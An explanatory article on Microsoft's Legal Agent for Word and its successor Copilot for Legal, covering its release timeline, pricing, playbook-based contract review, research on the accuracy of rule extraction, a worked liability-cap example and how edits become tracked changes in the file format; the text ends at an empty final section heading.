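# Microsoft's Legal Agent in Word: how it reviews and edits contracts

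## What the Legal Agent is and how it was released

The Legal Agent is a contract review tool inside Microsoft Word. It checks a contract against an organisation's own rules, answers questions about the text and proposes edits, which a lawyer accepts or rejects. Microsoft released it on 30 April 2026 as a preview for customers in the United States and opened the preview to the rest of the world in June. On 15 October 2026 the company made the tool's functions generally available as part of a larger package, Copilot for Legal. Both the preview and the package run within Microsoft 365 Copilot, the paid AI assistant for Microsoft's office programs, and require a licence for it.

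### How lawyers review a contract

Most business contracts start as one side's draft. Suppose a software company wants to sell a booking system to a hospital. The company's lawyer sends over a Word file of perhaps thirty pages. It is divided into clauses, numbered provisions that each settle one matter, such as the price or who pays if the system fails. The hospital's lawyer reads every clause, rewrites any wording the hospital can't accept, and sends the file back to the counterparty, the other side in the negotiation. The counterparty's lawyer agrees to some of the new wording, strikes out the rest and adds a few changes. The file can go back and forth for weeks.

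Such an exchange would be hard to follow without tracked changes, Word's record of insertions and deletions. While the function is on, deleted words stay visible with a line through them and new words appear in colour. Word stores the author and date of each change, and a later reader can accept or reject each one separately. Lawyers call a marked-up draft a redline, and also use the word for a single edit in it. A good redline changes as little text as possible, because if a lawyer replaces a whole paragraph to change one number, the counterparty has to reread the paragraph to find the change.

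An organisation that signs many similar contracts usually writes a playbook stating which terms it prefers, accepts as a fallback or refuses. The hospital's playbook might list two years' fees as the preferred limit on the supplier's liability, one year's fees as the fallback, and anything lower as unacceptable. Much of contract review then consists of finding the relevant clauses and comparing them with the playbook. The work is slow and repetitive, and missing a clause can be expensive.

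Software makers now give part of this work to language models, AI systems trained on text that generate text in response to a prompt. An agent is a language model connected to tools and a procedure so that it can carry out a task in several steps. While a chatbot might explain what a liability cap is, an agent can find the cap in the contract, compare it with the playbook and draft the edit.

With a contract open in Word, the Legal Agent goes through the clauses, flags those that depart from a playbook and suggests wording that would bring them into line. It also makes edits on instruction, entering them as tracked changes, and can add comments to explain them. It answers questions about the agreement and links to the passages its answers are based on. It can compare versions of a contract, and it keeps any earlier tracked changes separate from its own proposals. Sumit Chauhan, the president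 of Microsoft's Office Product Group, listed these functions when announcing the tool. Chauhan (2026), in *Word*, added that Microsoft had built it with "legal engineers", people who turn legal work into procedures that software can follow. Microsoft's *Legal Agent*, the tool's transparency document, describes all of the tool's output as advisory only.

### The engineers from Robin AI

At least some of those legal engineers came from Robin AI, a London start-up that sold contract review software. Its main product was an add-in for Word, so its staff had already spent years on the problem Microsoft wanted to solve. The company also handled contract work for clients as a managed service. By late 2024 it had raised at least $61.5 million, according to Bloomberg Law's *Microsoft Brings Former Robin AI Legal Tech Employees Into Fold* (2026).

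Robin AI could not close a further funding round in 2025. ComplexDiscovery's *Microsoft puts Legal Agent inside Word, sharpening contract-review competition* gives the size of the round as roughly $50 million. The company cut costs and looked for a buyer. In December 2025 Scissero, a law firm that combines generative AI with legal services, took over the managed services business but not the engineers.

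Microsoft had hired at least 18 former Robin AI employees by the middle of January 2026, according to a Bloomberg Law report of 14 January. Five days earlier, Artificial Lawyer's *Microsoft ‘To Acqui-Hire Robin AI Tech Team’* (2026) cited a source close to the deal who described it as nearly finished and said the group, from the London and New York offices, "could number several dozen". That was one person's estimate before the deal had closed. ComplexDiscovery later wrote of "an 18-person team", although Bloomberg had given 18 as a minimum.

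Microsoft hired "several employees" from Robin AI but did not buy the company, as a spokesperson confirmed in Legal IT Insider's *Microsoft hires raft of Robin AI engineers to bolster its Word team*. The most senior recruit, Carina Negreanu, became a partner group manager in the Word team. Bloomberg Law describes Negreanu as Robin AI's former chief technology officer, and Legal IT Insider as its former vice-president of AI. Gabrielle Montet and Kitty Boxall, both formerly in legal engineering at Robin AI, became product managers. Richard Robinson, the former Clifford Chance lawyer who started Robin AI in 2019, joined neither Microsoft nor Scissero.

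In January, Artificial Lawyer's source did not expect a dedicated legal tool and thought the team would more likely improve the parts of Word that lawyers already used most. Microsoft launched a dedicated tool less than four months later, and Artificial Lawyer's *Microsoft Launches Its Own Legal Agent For Word* reported that the Robin AI team had been "integral" to it. The article named no source for this, and Chauhan's announcement does not mention Robin AI. However, AIChief's *Microsoft wants lawyers to trust its new AI agent in Word documents*, a repost of a story from The Verge, also traces the tool to the former Robin AI engineers, and their job titles are consistent with this. It is unclear how much of the software existed before they arrived.

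### From the April preview to the October release

The first visible step came on 8 April 2026, when Microsoft announced new general editing functions for Copilot in Word. Copilot could now turn on tracked changes, edit individual words, read and answer margin comments, and insert and update a table of contents. Artificial Lawyer's *Microsoft Copilot Specifically Targets Lawyers With New Capabilities* reports that Microsoft aimed these functions at "legal, finance, and compliance professionals" and offered them only through Frontier, its opt-in program for early access to unfinished Copilot features. Contract review against a playbook came only with the Legal Agent, which ComplexDiscovery treats as a separately designed product and not a new name for the April functions.

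Chauhan announced the Legal Agent on 30 April, and the preview opened the same day. Legal IT Insider published *Microsoft releases new Legal Agent for Word* that day too, but much of the press covered it on 1 May, so some accounts date the launch a day late.

On 12 June, Microsoft told the administrators of its business customers that the preview would open worldwide in the middle of the month. Microsoft (2026) revised this notice six times before it expired in November. Customers see only the current version of such notices, but an online archive keeps the earlier ones, which show how often Microsoft postponed general availability, the point at which it offers a product to all paying customers as finished. The first planned date was early July, according to Collab365's *Microsoft expands Legal agent for Word to Frontier tenants*, a summary of the June notice. By 29 July, Microsoft (2026)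 had moved the date to mid-August, and more changes followed.

| Version of the notice | Planned general release |
|---|---|
| June | early July |
| 29 July | mid-August |
| 12 August (probably) | early September |
| 24 August | early October |
| 7 October | no date; a separate notice to follow |

The September date is known only from Microsoft's 24 August update, which gave it as the previous plan. The 12 August edit most likely introduced it. Microsoft gave no reasons for the schedule changes. In its updates of 29 July and 24 August, it mentioned a new timeline and thanked customers for their patience. The Legal Agent became generally available on 15 October, just over three months after the date first planned.

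The revisions also changed the product's name. In August the notice still called it the "Legal agent". By 7 October Microsoft had replaced this with "Copilot for Legal" throughout, even in the description of the American preview in the spring, so the final version wrongly suggests that the product had that name in April. However, Microsoft's guide to the October release is still titled *Get started with the Legal Agent (Frontier)*, and *Microsoft Copilot for Legal* (Lamiroy, 2026) reported in November that the legal functions still appeared as "Legal Agent" in Word's Copilot menu.

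### Who could use the preview

In its 30 April notice to administrators, Microsoft (2026) limited the preview to organisations based in the United States that had joined the Frontier program. Each user needed a Microsoft 365 Copilot licence and the desktop version of Word for Windows, version 2604 (April 2026) or later. The Legal Agent required no installation. Once an organisation had joined Frontier, the agent was on for everyone with a licence, and Microsoft provided no separate switch to turn it off. An administrator who wanted other Frontier features but not this one could keep it from users only through broader measures, such as withdrawing their Copilot licences.

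Several customers who thought they met the conditions could not find the tool. Chauhan's post had said users might need to restart Word. In the comments, a customer posting as GordyK said the agent did not appear and asked whether Microsoft was releasing it in stages. A Microsoft employee recommended a restart. Another customer replied that their organisation was in Frontier but the agent was still missing after a restart. A lawyer who does outside work for Microsoft and had hoped to test the tool reported the same problem.

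GordyK eventually worked out an explanation, after what the customer described as "a whole conversation with Copilot". The likely culprit was the update channel, the schedule on which an organisation receives new versions of Word. GordyK's organisation used a monthly channel, and the agent seemed to need the Current Channel, which brings new functions sooner. GordyK then posted a list of five conditions:

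- membership of the Frontier program
- a full Copilot licence
- desktop Word
- the Current Channel
- a setting that admits the AI company Anthropic as a subprocessor, an outside company that handles customer data on Microsoft's behalf

Chauhan's post named the Frontier program and Windows desktop, and the administrators' notice added the licence. Neither included the update channel or the Anthropic setting. GordyK, a customer, put the list together partly from a chatbot's answers. A Microsoft employee thanked GordyK for it but did not confirm it, promising only that the team would look into further guidance. The version requirement also suggests that the update channel matters, because on launch day a copy of Word on a slower channel would probably not yet have reached version 2604.

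The June expansion removed the restriction to the United States but still required Frontier access, a licence and desktop Word. The preview stayed small, with more than 1,800 users by 15 October, according to Microsoft figures reported by Ambrogi (2026) in *Microsoft Launches Copilot for Legal*.

### What changed in October

Copilot for Legal covers much more than the Legal Agent, the tool it grew out of. It has more than 20 skills, which are reusable sets of instructions that each prepare an AI agent for one kind of task. Microsoft sorts them into five areas, listed by Ambrogi. One is reviewing and redlining, which the Legal Agent does. Another is drafting, where Copilot can turn an approved earlier contract into a template and fill in the blanks with information from the lawyer. Skills in a third area extract deadlines and commitments from signed agreements and identify which terms are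 still in force. The remaining skills turn research into written guidance and help run a case or transaction, for instance by building a chronology or converting a record of a meeting into formal minutes. More than two dozen legal software companies, some of them competitors, also supply plugins that connect their products to Copilot.

Microsoft provides the skills through two of its own plugins, one for Word and one for Cowork, the Copilot workspace for tasks that run across several files and programs. The preview had worked only in Word. Lamiroy gives the example of using Cowork to analyse a folder of contracts, build a spreadsheet that tracks compliance and draft an email with a summary.

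Commercial customers worldwide who have a Microsoft 365 Copilot licence can now use the legal skills without joining Frontier. In desktop Word, the plugin is on by default. According to Microsoft's *Get started with the Legal Agent (Frontier)*, Copilot detects that the open document is a legal one, applies its legal skills to whatever the user asks, and tends to keep doing so for the rest of the chat. In the preview, users had to pick the Legal Agent from a menu. Now a sales manager with a Copilot licence who opens a customer contract and asks for a change may trigger the legal skills without knowing they exist.

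Users can now switch the plugin off, which they could not do in the preview. The setting is under "Manage plugins & skills" in the three-dot menu of the Copilot sidebar. In Cowork, by contrast, each user has to add the legal plugin manually before it works.

### What it costs

Microsoft does not sell a separate licence for the legal tools. The Copilot licence costs $30 per user per month, a price Millward (2026) confirmed in September in *Microsoft Enables Consumption Billing By Default For Copilot Business*. This is in addition to the ordinary subscription to Microsoft's office programs, according to the North Carolina Bar Association's *10 Ways Lawyers Can Use Copilot for 365 in Microsoft Word*. ComplexDiscovery estimated that to try the preview, a legal department that already had the licences needed only an administrator to spend a few minutes turning on Frontier.

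Whether the October release brings extra charges depends on where a lawyer uses it. Lamiroy writes that Copilot for Legal runs on Copilot Credits, which Microsoft bills by use. Taken literally, that would mean a charge for every contract review, but Microsoft's general price rules suggest that the charges are narrower. In June, Microsoft's *Copilot Cowork is now generally available* (2026) listed Copilot in Word as covered by the monthly licence and applied usage billing only to Cowork. Asböck (2026), in *Updates to the Copilot Premium pricing model*, found the same division in the price changes that Microsoft announced in September. None of these rules mentions the legal plugins, but if they apply as written, a playbook review in Word normally costs nothing beyond the licence, while a Cowork job that uses the legal skills costs credits.

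Two exceptions apply in Word. The most capable models cost credits wherever a user selects them. The licence also has usage limits, and a user who reaches one can either let Copilot choose the model at no extra cost or continue with credits. Microsoft says most users never reach a limit.

A credit costs one cent. Microsoft calculates the price of a Cowork task from the model, the material the system has to retrieve, the tools it calls and the running time. In the examples Millward reports, a light task such as a weekly status update takes up to 300 credits, or $3. A medium task, which draws on many sources and produces several documents, takes up to 700, or $7, and heavy analysis costs more. Lamiroy's folder of contracts, with its spreadsheet and email, looks like a medium task if the folder is small. Ten such jobs in a month would then cost anywhere from the price of the licence to more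 than twice that.

Microsoft does not apply these charges until an administrator has created a spending policy, which can include a limit for each user, Millward reported in September. However, Microsoft decided to turn usage billing on by default for new subscriptions bought through resellers to the Copilot Business plan, which is for small and midsize businesses and allows up to 300 users. It postponed the start of this change from 2 November to 1 December 2026. Millward (2026) reported in *Microsoft Delays Default Copilot Usage-Based Billing To Dec. 1* that these subscriptions come with a limit of 4,000 credits, or $40, per user per month, which the customer can adjust.

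## How it checks a contract against a playbook

In a playbook review, Copilot first turns the playbook into rules and the user corrects them. Copilot then compares the contract with the rules and suggests edits. Microsoft's user guide for the Legal Agent preview and the new version it wrote for Copilot for Legal in October both give this basic order. The guides cover the steps a user sees, but Microsoft has published very little about how the software carries them out. Most of what follows about its inner workings is therefore inferred from the guides, Chauhan's launch post and designers' detailed descriptions of similar systems.

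### From a Word file to a list of rules

In Copilot for Legal, the user opens the contract in Word and types a request such as "Review this contract using a playbook". When prompted, the user uploads the playbook from the computer or picks it from the organisation's Microsoft 365 files. The playbook must be a .docx file, so legal departments have to convert playbooks kept as PDFs or spreadsheets first.

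Copilot then splits the playbook into topics, each with its own rules and example clauses. Microsoft doesn't define a topic, but many playbooks have a heading for each subject, such as liability, confidentiality or termination, and the topics probably follow those headings. A rule is a requirement that a contract can meet or fail, for instance that the customer has at least 30 days to pay an invoice. An example clause gives wording the organisation would accept.

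The user reads the rules, corrects any that are wrong and clicks "Run Review". This check deserves time because if Copilot has misread one sentence of the playbook, every finding that depends on it will be wrong in the same way, and the results will still look consistent.

The preview turned each playbook into a skill. Since October, "Review contract" has been the skill, and Copilot uses it to work through the playbook. The October guide has no step for saving the corrected rules. If Copilot doesn't keep them, a lawyer who reviews ten contracts against one playbook has to check the converted rules ten times, and they may differ slightly each time.

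### Results, one topic at a time

The results start to appear after a few minutes, topic by topic. The user can open each topic to read a detailed analysis and see which rules Copilot applied. If the contract needs a change to comply, Copilot suggests an edit. When the user accepts the edit, Word enters it as a tracked change. The user can also dismiss an edit, or accept them all at once with "Accept All".

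Chauhan's post described the review as running "clause by clause", which differs slightly from working by topic. A lawyer working clause by clause goes through the contract and checks which rules apply to each provision, while one working by topic goes through the playbook and checks which parts of the contract bear on each subject. Working by topic is better for finding gaps, because the liability topic comes up even if the contract has no liability clause. It is worse for finding unexpected terms. If the supplier has added a fee for hiring away its staff and the playbook has no topic on hiring, a review that follows only the playbook's topics may never reach that clause. Microsoft may combine the two methods, but the guides describe only the review by topic.

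The preview marked its results in four colours. One meant that the playbook's guidance was not relevant to the contract, as with rules on personal data in a contract to buy office chairs. Another meant that the contract complied with the guidance. The third meant that existing wording needed to change, and the fourth meant that a whole clause needed to be added or removed.

Users had good reason to check the first two colours as well as the last two. If a contract had no clause on data breaches, Copilot might mark the playbook's data rules as not relevant instead of marking the clause as missing. It would then suggest no edit, so a user who read only the suggested edits wouldn't notice. The scheme also had no separate colour for a fallback, so a clause that met the organisation's second choice but not its first had to count as either compliant or needing a change.

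Microsoft left the four markings out of the October guide, which mentions only the analysis, the list of rules and the suggested edits. The software may still use colours.

### Why Copilot rewrites the playbook first

Lawyers write playbooks for other lawyers. A typical entry combines the preferred term, sample wording, a brief explanation of why the term matters, a concession for important suppliers and the name of a person to ask. A colleague can work with that, but software needs an exact definition of what counts as a failure before it can compare the entry with a contract.

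Microsoft hasn't explained why its tool converts the playbook, but there is some evidence from a similar system that the step helps. *PolicyGuard* (Malik, Singh and Azad, 2026) describes software built at Fujitsu Research that checks non-disclosure agreements (NDAs), contracts in which companies promise to keep each other's information secret. The software first turns each playbook entry into a card with a plainly worded rule. Playbooks often express a requirement through examples or preferred wording, so the software then rewrites the rule to capture the effect the company wants to avoid, however a contract words it. Next, it breaks the rule into small true-or-false questions. In one example, the company wants any secret disclosed orally to be confirmed in writing within 10 days. The language model answers questions such as whether the contract's deadline is 10 days or less, and an ordinary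 program applies the rule to the answers.

Malik and colleagues tested this on 95 playbook entries and five NDAs, which gave the company's legal team 475 decisions to verify. They ran every test ten times with OpenAI's GPT-4.1, which was already more than a year old.

| What the model received | Correct in a single run | Correct in all ten runs |
|---|---|---|
| Original playbook text | 76.1% | 69.1% |
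| Rewritten rule only | 82.0% | 77.2% |
| Original text and rewritten rule | 84.4% | 79.3% |
| Full system, with questions and a program | 93.4% | 92.1% |

These percentages can mislead because most of the contract terms complied. A program that called everything compliant would have scored 86.5%, more than any of the first three methods. The F1 score is a stricter measure of how well a method finds violations, and it falls both when the method misses real ones and when it raises false alarms. The full system's F1 score was 73.7 out of 100, compared with 42.2 for simply prompting the model with the playbook text. The prompted model's main fault was too many false alarms.

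The advantage may also shrink as models improve. On a smaller set of 40 entries and four contracts, Malik and colleagues gave the original playbook text to Claude Cowork, an Anthropic product with a similar name to Microsoft's Cowork. With Opus 4.6, Claude Cowork reached 85.0% accuracy, close to the 87.1% PolicyGuard achieved with the older Sonnet 4.5. Rewriting the playbook would still be useful if the gap closed, because the user gets a list of rules to correct before the review starts.

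In Microsoft's tool, the language model probably decides whether a clause complies, so the answer could vary from one run to the next. Nothing in Chauhan's post or the guides suggests that a conventional program makes that decision, as one does in PolicyGuard's last step. The post does mention a deterministic layer, meaning one that always gives the same output for the same input, but that layer handles the edits to the Word file.

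### What the rules can lose

The table also shows that the model did better with the original text and the rule together than with the rule alone, so rewriting the text as a rule presumably left out something useful. Microsoft hasn't disclosed whether Copilot goes back to the original playbook during the review or relies only on the rules and example clauses.

Language models can easily lose conditions when they turn legal text into rules. In *Executable Governance for AI*, Datla, Vurity and colleagues (2025) used language models to convert laws and standards, including parts of the EU's AI Act and the American health privacy rule, into structured rules. When they fed in one sentence at a time, the rules were incomplete wherever a sentence depended on a qualification next to it. Whole paragraphs worked best. The researchers then scored the output from 0 to 1 on its similarity to rules that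 people had extracted from the same texts. With GPT-5-mini, exceptions scored 0.91 but conditions only 0.44. The score for exceptions may be inflated, since many rules have no exception and an empty field is easy to match.

For example, a playbook might accept a weaker liability clause "for contracts under $100,000 a year". If the conversion drops those words, the concession applies to every contract. Even if it keeps them, Copilot has to work out the annual value, and the price may be in a separate order form that the user hasn't attached.

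A rule can also lose the order of preference between a first request and its fallback. For example, "Ask for 12 months, settle for 6" can become "at least 6 months". The shortened rule accurately describes what the organisation will sign, but a contract that offers 8 months passes without comment, so the lawyer never asks for the full 12.

Exceptions can be lost when they are written apart from the rules they modify, for example in an introduction stating that none of the rules apply to free trials. Rules that cover several clauses are even harder to handle. A company may accept a low liability cap if the supplier has good insurance, but splitting the playbook by topic could put liability and insurance under separate headings, with no record that the insurance makes up for the low cap.

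A quick look at the rules may not catch such losses. *Extracting Next Generation Access Control Policies from Natural Language Using LLMs* (2026) covers a related task, turning written policies on who may use which data into machine-readable rules. The faulty rules that its automatic check missed had dropped a condition or named the wrong object but stayed close to the original sentence's wording. Because such rules look right, a lawyer has to compare every rule with the playbook entry it came from to find the mistakes.

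### Why Microsoft warned against reviewing through the chat

In its guide to the preview, Microsoft warned users not to attempt a full contract review through the ordinary chat. The reason seems to be that Copilot works best on one issue at a time, as Microsoft says in a tip that also appears in the October guide. Microsoft advises against requests like "Remediate all of the risks for the buyer" and recommends naming the clause and the change. A request to fix every risk leaves the language model to decide what counts as a risk, where to look and when to stop, most of which a playbook review settles in advance.

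*How to Use the Copilot Legal Agent to Redline Documents in Word*, a Chris Menard Training demonstration from the preview, shows a review without a playbook. A software trainer who is not a lawyer asked the Legal Agent, through the chat, to compare a sample employee NDA with "a typical company-favorable employee NDA position". In about a minute, the agent produced six comments, each with an issue, a risk and replacement wording. It suggested tracked changes only after a second request.

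The trainer was pleased and compared the result to the work of a junior reviewer. That comparison seems fair for finding weak spots in an unfamiliar document. However, the agent judged the contract against a typical agreement as represented in the model, which may not match what the company wants. A user also can't tell from six comments whether the agent found the other clauses acceptable or didn't check them.

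Since the October release, a playbook review starts with a typed request in the same chat as a general review, so the two are easier to confuse. A user who types only "review this contract" might get a general answer and mistake it for a playbook review. Users can tell that the playbook review has started by the prompt for a playbook file and the "Run Review" button.

### A worked example

Suppose a retailer wants to buy software for its loyalty-card scheme at $20,000 a month. The supplier sends a draft, and the retailer's lawyer runs a playbook review. Microsoft doesn't publish the format of its extracted rules, so the layout and wording below are invented.

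| Step | Text |
|---|---|
| Playbook entry | "The supplier's liability cap should be at least 12 months' fees. If the supplier refuses, we can accept 6." |
| Extracted rule | The cap on the supplier's liability is at least 12 months' fees. Fallback: at least 6 months' fees. |
| Clause 12 of the draft | "The Supplier's total liability shall not exceed the Fees for the three (3) months before the claim." |
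| Finding | Needs a change. A cap of 3 months' fees is below both the preferred term and the fallback. |
| Suggested edit | Delete "three (3)" and insert "twelve (12)". |

This small edit raises the cap from $60,000 to $240,000. If a software failure costs the retailer $150,000 in sales that the contract allows it to claim, the retailer recovers $60,000 under the draft and the full $150,000 under the edited clause.

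Copilot should propose 12 months here and leave the 6-month fallback for a later round. An edit to 6 months would also satisfy the playbook, but it would give up $120,000 of cover before the supplier had objected. The lawyer should also read any comment that Copilot attaches to the edit, because if it mentions that 6 months would be acceptable and is left in the file, the supplier will learn the retailer's fallback.

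The review has worked well so far. But suppose clause 19, several pages later and under the heading "Data protection", says, "The limit in clause 12 does not apply to losses caused by a breach of customer data." Lawyers call this kind of exception a carve-out. Both clauses are ordinary. *ACORD* (2025), a collection of contract searches that legal experts annotated, includes a search for a cap equal to 12 months' payment and searches for carve-outs, including some for confidentiality.

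The amount the retailer can recover now depends on what went wrong.

| Loss | Clause 12 alone | Clauses 12 and 19 together | Both clauses, after the edit |
|---|---|---|---|
| $150,000 from an outage | $60,000 | $60,000 | $150,000 |
| $500,000 from a data breach | $60,000 | $500,000 | $500,000 |

If Copilot assesses the liability topic from clause 12 alone, it may report that the retailer can never recover more than $60,000, when the limit for a data breach is $500,000. The suggested edit is still good, but a lawyer who relies on the analysis might bargain with the supplier for protection that the contract already gives.

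The opposite mistake would cost the retailer more. The playbook's example clause might begin "Notwithstanding any other provision of this Agreement", which means that it overrides everything else in the contract. If Copilot replaced the whole of clause 12 with this wording and set the cap at 12 months, the liability topic would now comply, and the data protection topic would still pass because clause 19 hadn't changed. But the new clause 12 would override the carve-out, reducing the retailer's recovery for the data breach from $500,000 before the review to $240,000.

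Definitions can cause similar trouble. Suppose clause 1 defines "Fees" as the subscription charge of $14,000 a month and leaves out the $6,000 a month for support. The edited clause would have the right number of months, but a cap of twelve months' Fees would be $168,000, which is $72,000 lower than the retailer's lawyer thinks.

### How likely such mistakes are

Whether Copilot would make these mistakes depends on how much of the contract the model gets while it works on a topic. If it gets the whole document each time, it has clauses 1 and 19 but must still connect them with clause 12. If it gets only passages picked out by a search, those two clauses may be missing. *Copilot for Legal*, Microsoft's transparency document for the October release, states that Copilot can analyse full agreements but doesn't describe what happens within a playbook review. It warns that Copilot may miss relevant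 clauses or misapply the playbook in long or complex documents, as Microsoft had already warned for the preview.

Research on other systems suggests the risk is real. In *When Local Definitions Are Missing*, Wu and Xiao (2026) tested what language models do when a contract gives a familiar word a special meaning and the model doesn't see the definition. In one distribution agreement, "Trademarks" meant only the names listed in an exhibit, and the distributor had to report unauthorised use of the Trademarks. When asked whether that duty covered a confusingly similar name that was not on the list, GPT-5.6-terra answered correctly only when it was given the definition. When Wu and Xiao used search to select passages from contracts, only 29% to 44% of the sets of passages included the relevant definition.

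Supplying the definition raised the model's accuracy from 78.7% to 84.0% on 1,500 contract questions, a sample weighted towards hard ones. With the definitions, the model corrected 163 of its 320 errors but got 83 questions wrong that it had previously answered correctly. These figures are rough, because language models wrote most of the questions and answers, and some of the answers were faulty. Still, they suggest that showing the model more of the contract would not solve the problem by itself.

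Running the review again is not a dependable check either. In a separate test with invented vocabulary, Wu and Xiao asked the model DeepSeek V4 Flash the same questions ten more times. For 41% of the questions it had first got wrong, it gave the same wrong answer all ten times. A second run may expose findings that change between runs, but it can miss errors that repeat.

Copilot for Legal has separate skills that check defined terms and cross-references for faults. They may be useful before a playbook review, but the definition of "Fees" in the example would probably pass, because it is sound as a definition and only narrower than the retailer assumed. Ambrogi also reported in October that Microsoft was about to preview a way to move between defined terms and their definitions in Word, which would make it quicker for a lawyer to check what a term covers by hand.

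### Only playbooks, and only as good as the playbook

Copilot cannot run this kind of review from a template or another contract. Many legal departments have no playbook. They work from a template, and their lawyers know from experience which parts of it they can give up. They have to write a playbook first, because a template contains the preferred wording but usually doesn't include fallbacks or show which terms matter most.

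One of Copilot for Legal's new skills can help by drafting a playbook from earlier contracts. The draft needs careful checking because signed contracts include concessions. If a company accepted a cap of 6 months' fees from three powerful suppliers, the skill might record 6 months as the company's normal position. Microsoft also lists a skill, separate from the playbook review, that compares a document with commercial terms the parties have already agreed. It could catch a wrong price or date.

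Copilot's findings will be poor if the playbook is poor, however well Copilot applies it. If an entry is out of date, Copilot will suggest edits towards a position the company has abandoned. If an entry calls for a "reasonable" cap, the language model will decide whether 3 months' fees is reasonable, unless the user replaces the word with a number before clicking "Run Review". Malik and colleagues concluded from their tests that vague playbook language was a bigger obstacle than the way the model reasoned. Asking the model to reason step by step or in the form of a legal argument worked no better than a plain request.

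## How suggested edits become tracked changes

After Copilot suggests raising a liability cap from three months to twelve, the software still has to enter the change in the Word file. This is harder than it looks because the file contains a lot of content that isn't visible on the page, and a careless edit can damage it.

### What a Word file contains

A .docx file is a compressed folder of smaller files. The main one holds the document's text and labels, called elements, that identify each piece of text. The format, Office Open XML, is a published standard, so other companies can write programs that read and edit Word files.

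The body of a Word document contains paragraphs, and each paragraph contains one or more runs of text, as Microsoft's *The XML shape of WordprocessingML documents (LINQ to XML)* explains. A run is a stretch of text with the same formatting, so a sentence with one bold word in the middle has at least three runs. Word also splits runs for reasons a reader can't see, such as edits from different sessions, so even a short phrase like "three (3)" may be split across several runs.

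Word usually generates a clause's number instead of storing it as text. The paragraph has a property that names a list and a level within the list. docx4java's *ins (Inserted Numbering Properties)*, a page from an online copy of the standard, gives an example. Word counts the paragraphs in the list and displays "12" in front of the right one. To cross-refer to that clause, a lawyer can type "clause 12" by hand or insert a field, which looks up the current number of the paragraph that contains an invisible marker called a bookmark.

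In the file, a tracked deletion is an element wrapped around the old words, and a tracked insertion is an element wrapped around the new ones. Each element must have an identifier, but the author and date are optional, according to docx4java's *Revisions*. Word fills in both, but another program editing the file could leave them out or enter any author name.

*Accepting Revisions in Open XML Word-Processing Documents* (White, 2009), a Microsoft guide for programmers, describes how a program accepts a change. If the change is an insertion, the program removes the label and keeps the words, and if it is a deletion, the program removes both. Rejecting a change does the opposite. That part is easy, but White counts more than 40 elements that a program must handle, covering moved text, table cells, numbering and formatting. The Open XML standard defines how to store these elements but not what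 a program should do with them, so programmers outside Microsoft have to work some of that out themselves.

### Why replacing a whole paragraph causes damage

The simplest way to edit a clause with a language model is to have the model write a new version, then delete the old paragraph and insert the new one. This could cause several problems in the retailer's contract from the worked example.

Suppose the new paragraph lacks the numbering property. Once the lawyer accepts the change, clause 12 loses its number and every later clause moves up by one. If the supplier typed the cross-reference by hand, the data breach exception, now clause 18, still reads "The limit in clause 12", but clause 12 is now the old clause 13. The supplier could then argue that the exception no longer lifts the liability cap, and the retailer's $500,000 claim for a data breach would depend on how a court interprets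 the numbering mistake.

A field would have updated to match the new numbers, but only if its bookmark survived. A tracked deletion can contain bookmarks, as docx4java's *del (Deleted Run Content)* shows. If deleting the old paragraph also removes the bookmark, Word displays an error message instead of the clause number the next time it updates the field.

Deleting the invisible mark at the end of a paragraph also causes trouble, because it merges the paragraph with the next one. White explains that the merged paragraph takes its formatting from the second. If the next paragraph is the heading of clause 13, the liability cap becomes part of a heading. In a table, a program that accepts the deletion of a cell has to widen the neighbouring cell to fill the gap.

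Lawyers had these problems before they had AI. Clio's *Track Changes in Legal Documents* mentions numbering that shifts after a deletion, tables of contents that break mid-negotiation, and files that come back from the other side with altered styles. Clio's *The Limitations of AI Legal Drafting in Microsoft Word* adds that AI can draft a strong clause but can't by itself respect the structure of the document around it. Clio benefits from this argument because it sells its own Word tool, but the file format supports the claim.

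Even if nothing breaks, the redline is hard to review. Clause 12 has 17 words, counting "(3)" as one. Replacing the paragraph strikes out all 17 and inserts 17 more, although only two are different. The supplier's lawyer still has to check the other 15, because a language model may change more than it was asked to when it rewrites a sentence. If it changed "total liability" to "liability", the parties could later disagree about whether the cap applied to all claims together or to each one separately.

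### The liability cap as a small edit

A better edit touches only the two words that change. In slightly simplified form, clause 12 would then look like this in the file:

```xml
<w:r><w:t>The Supplier's total liability shall not exceed the Fees for the </w:t></w:r>
<w:del w:id="1" w:author="Retailer" w:date="2026-11-09T10:15:00Z">
  <w:r><w:delText>three (3)</w:delText></w:r>
</w:del>
<w:ins w:id="2" w:author="Retailer" w:date="2026-11-09T10:15:00Z">
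  <w:r><w:t>twelve (12)</w:t></w:r>
</w:ins>
<w:r><w:t> months before the claim.</w:t></w:r>
```

"w:r" marks a run, "w:t" text, "w:del" a deletion and "w:ins" an insertion. The clause began as a single run. The software splits it into the words before the change, the deleted words and the words after the change, and has to give each piece the original formatting. It then adds "twelve (12)" in the same formatting. The paragraph stays in place, so it keeps its number and any bookmark around the clause.

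A language model's answer can be turned into tracked changes like these in two obvious ways. The model can specify which words to remove and insert, or it can rewrite the whole clause and an ordinary program can compare the two versions and mark only the differences. Both methods give the same result for clause 12. When a clause is heavily rewritten, however, a word-by-word comparison can produce many small deletions and insertions that are harder to read than a new sentence. Good redlining software therefore also needs a rule for when to replace a larger piece of text.

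### What Microsoft has disclosed about its method

In the April announcement, Chauhan said the Legal Agent preview turns the Word file into a structured representation that preserves formatting, lists, tables and tracked changes. A "purpose-built insertion algorithm" then applies the edits and is meant to treat them consistently, whatever their origin. The deterministic layer also works on the edits, so the tool doesn't rely on a language model to "generate every revision directly". Chauhan said this design also reduces delay and cost. That is plausible because the markup for a clause can be several times as long as the clause itself, so a model that doesn't have to write the markup produces much less text.

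Ambrogi reports the same division of work in Copilot for Legal, with Copilot determining how a clause should change and Word applying the edit as a tracked change. Ambrogi doesn't mention the insertion algorithm, so it's unclear whether the October release uses the same one.

| Part of the process | What Microsoft has stated | What it has not published |
|---|---|---|
| Reading the file | The representation keeps formatting, lists, tables and tracked changes | Its design, and how it handles bookmarks and fields |
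| Deciding the change | Copilot determines how the clause should change | Whether the model supplies only the changed words or a whole new clause |
| Placing the edit | An insertion algorithm and a deterministic layer apply it | The rules, and what happens if two edits affect the same words |
| Earlier tracked changes | The tool keeps them separate from new proposals | How it stores a new edit to words that someone else has already changed |

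Chauhan's wording leaves some room. Software that doesn't rely on a language model for "every" revision may still rely on one for some.

Ordinary Copilot can also make small edits, having gained tracked changes "with word-level precision" three weeks earlier. However, a sample prompt for that feature in *Copilot in Word* (Hendrich, 2026) includes an instruction not to rewrite whole sentences unless necessary. Microsoft promises that the legal tools keep unnecessary edits to a minimum without such an instruction.

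### What fixed code can and cannot guarantee

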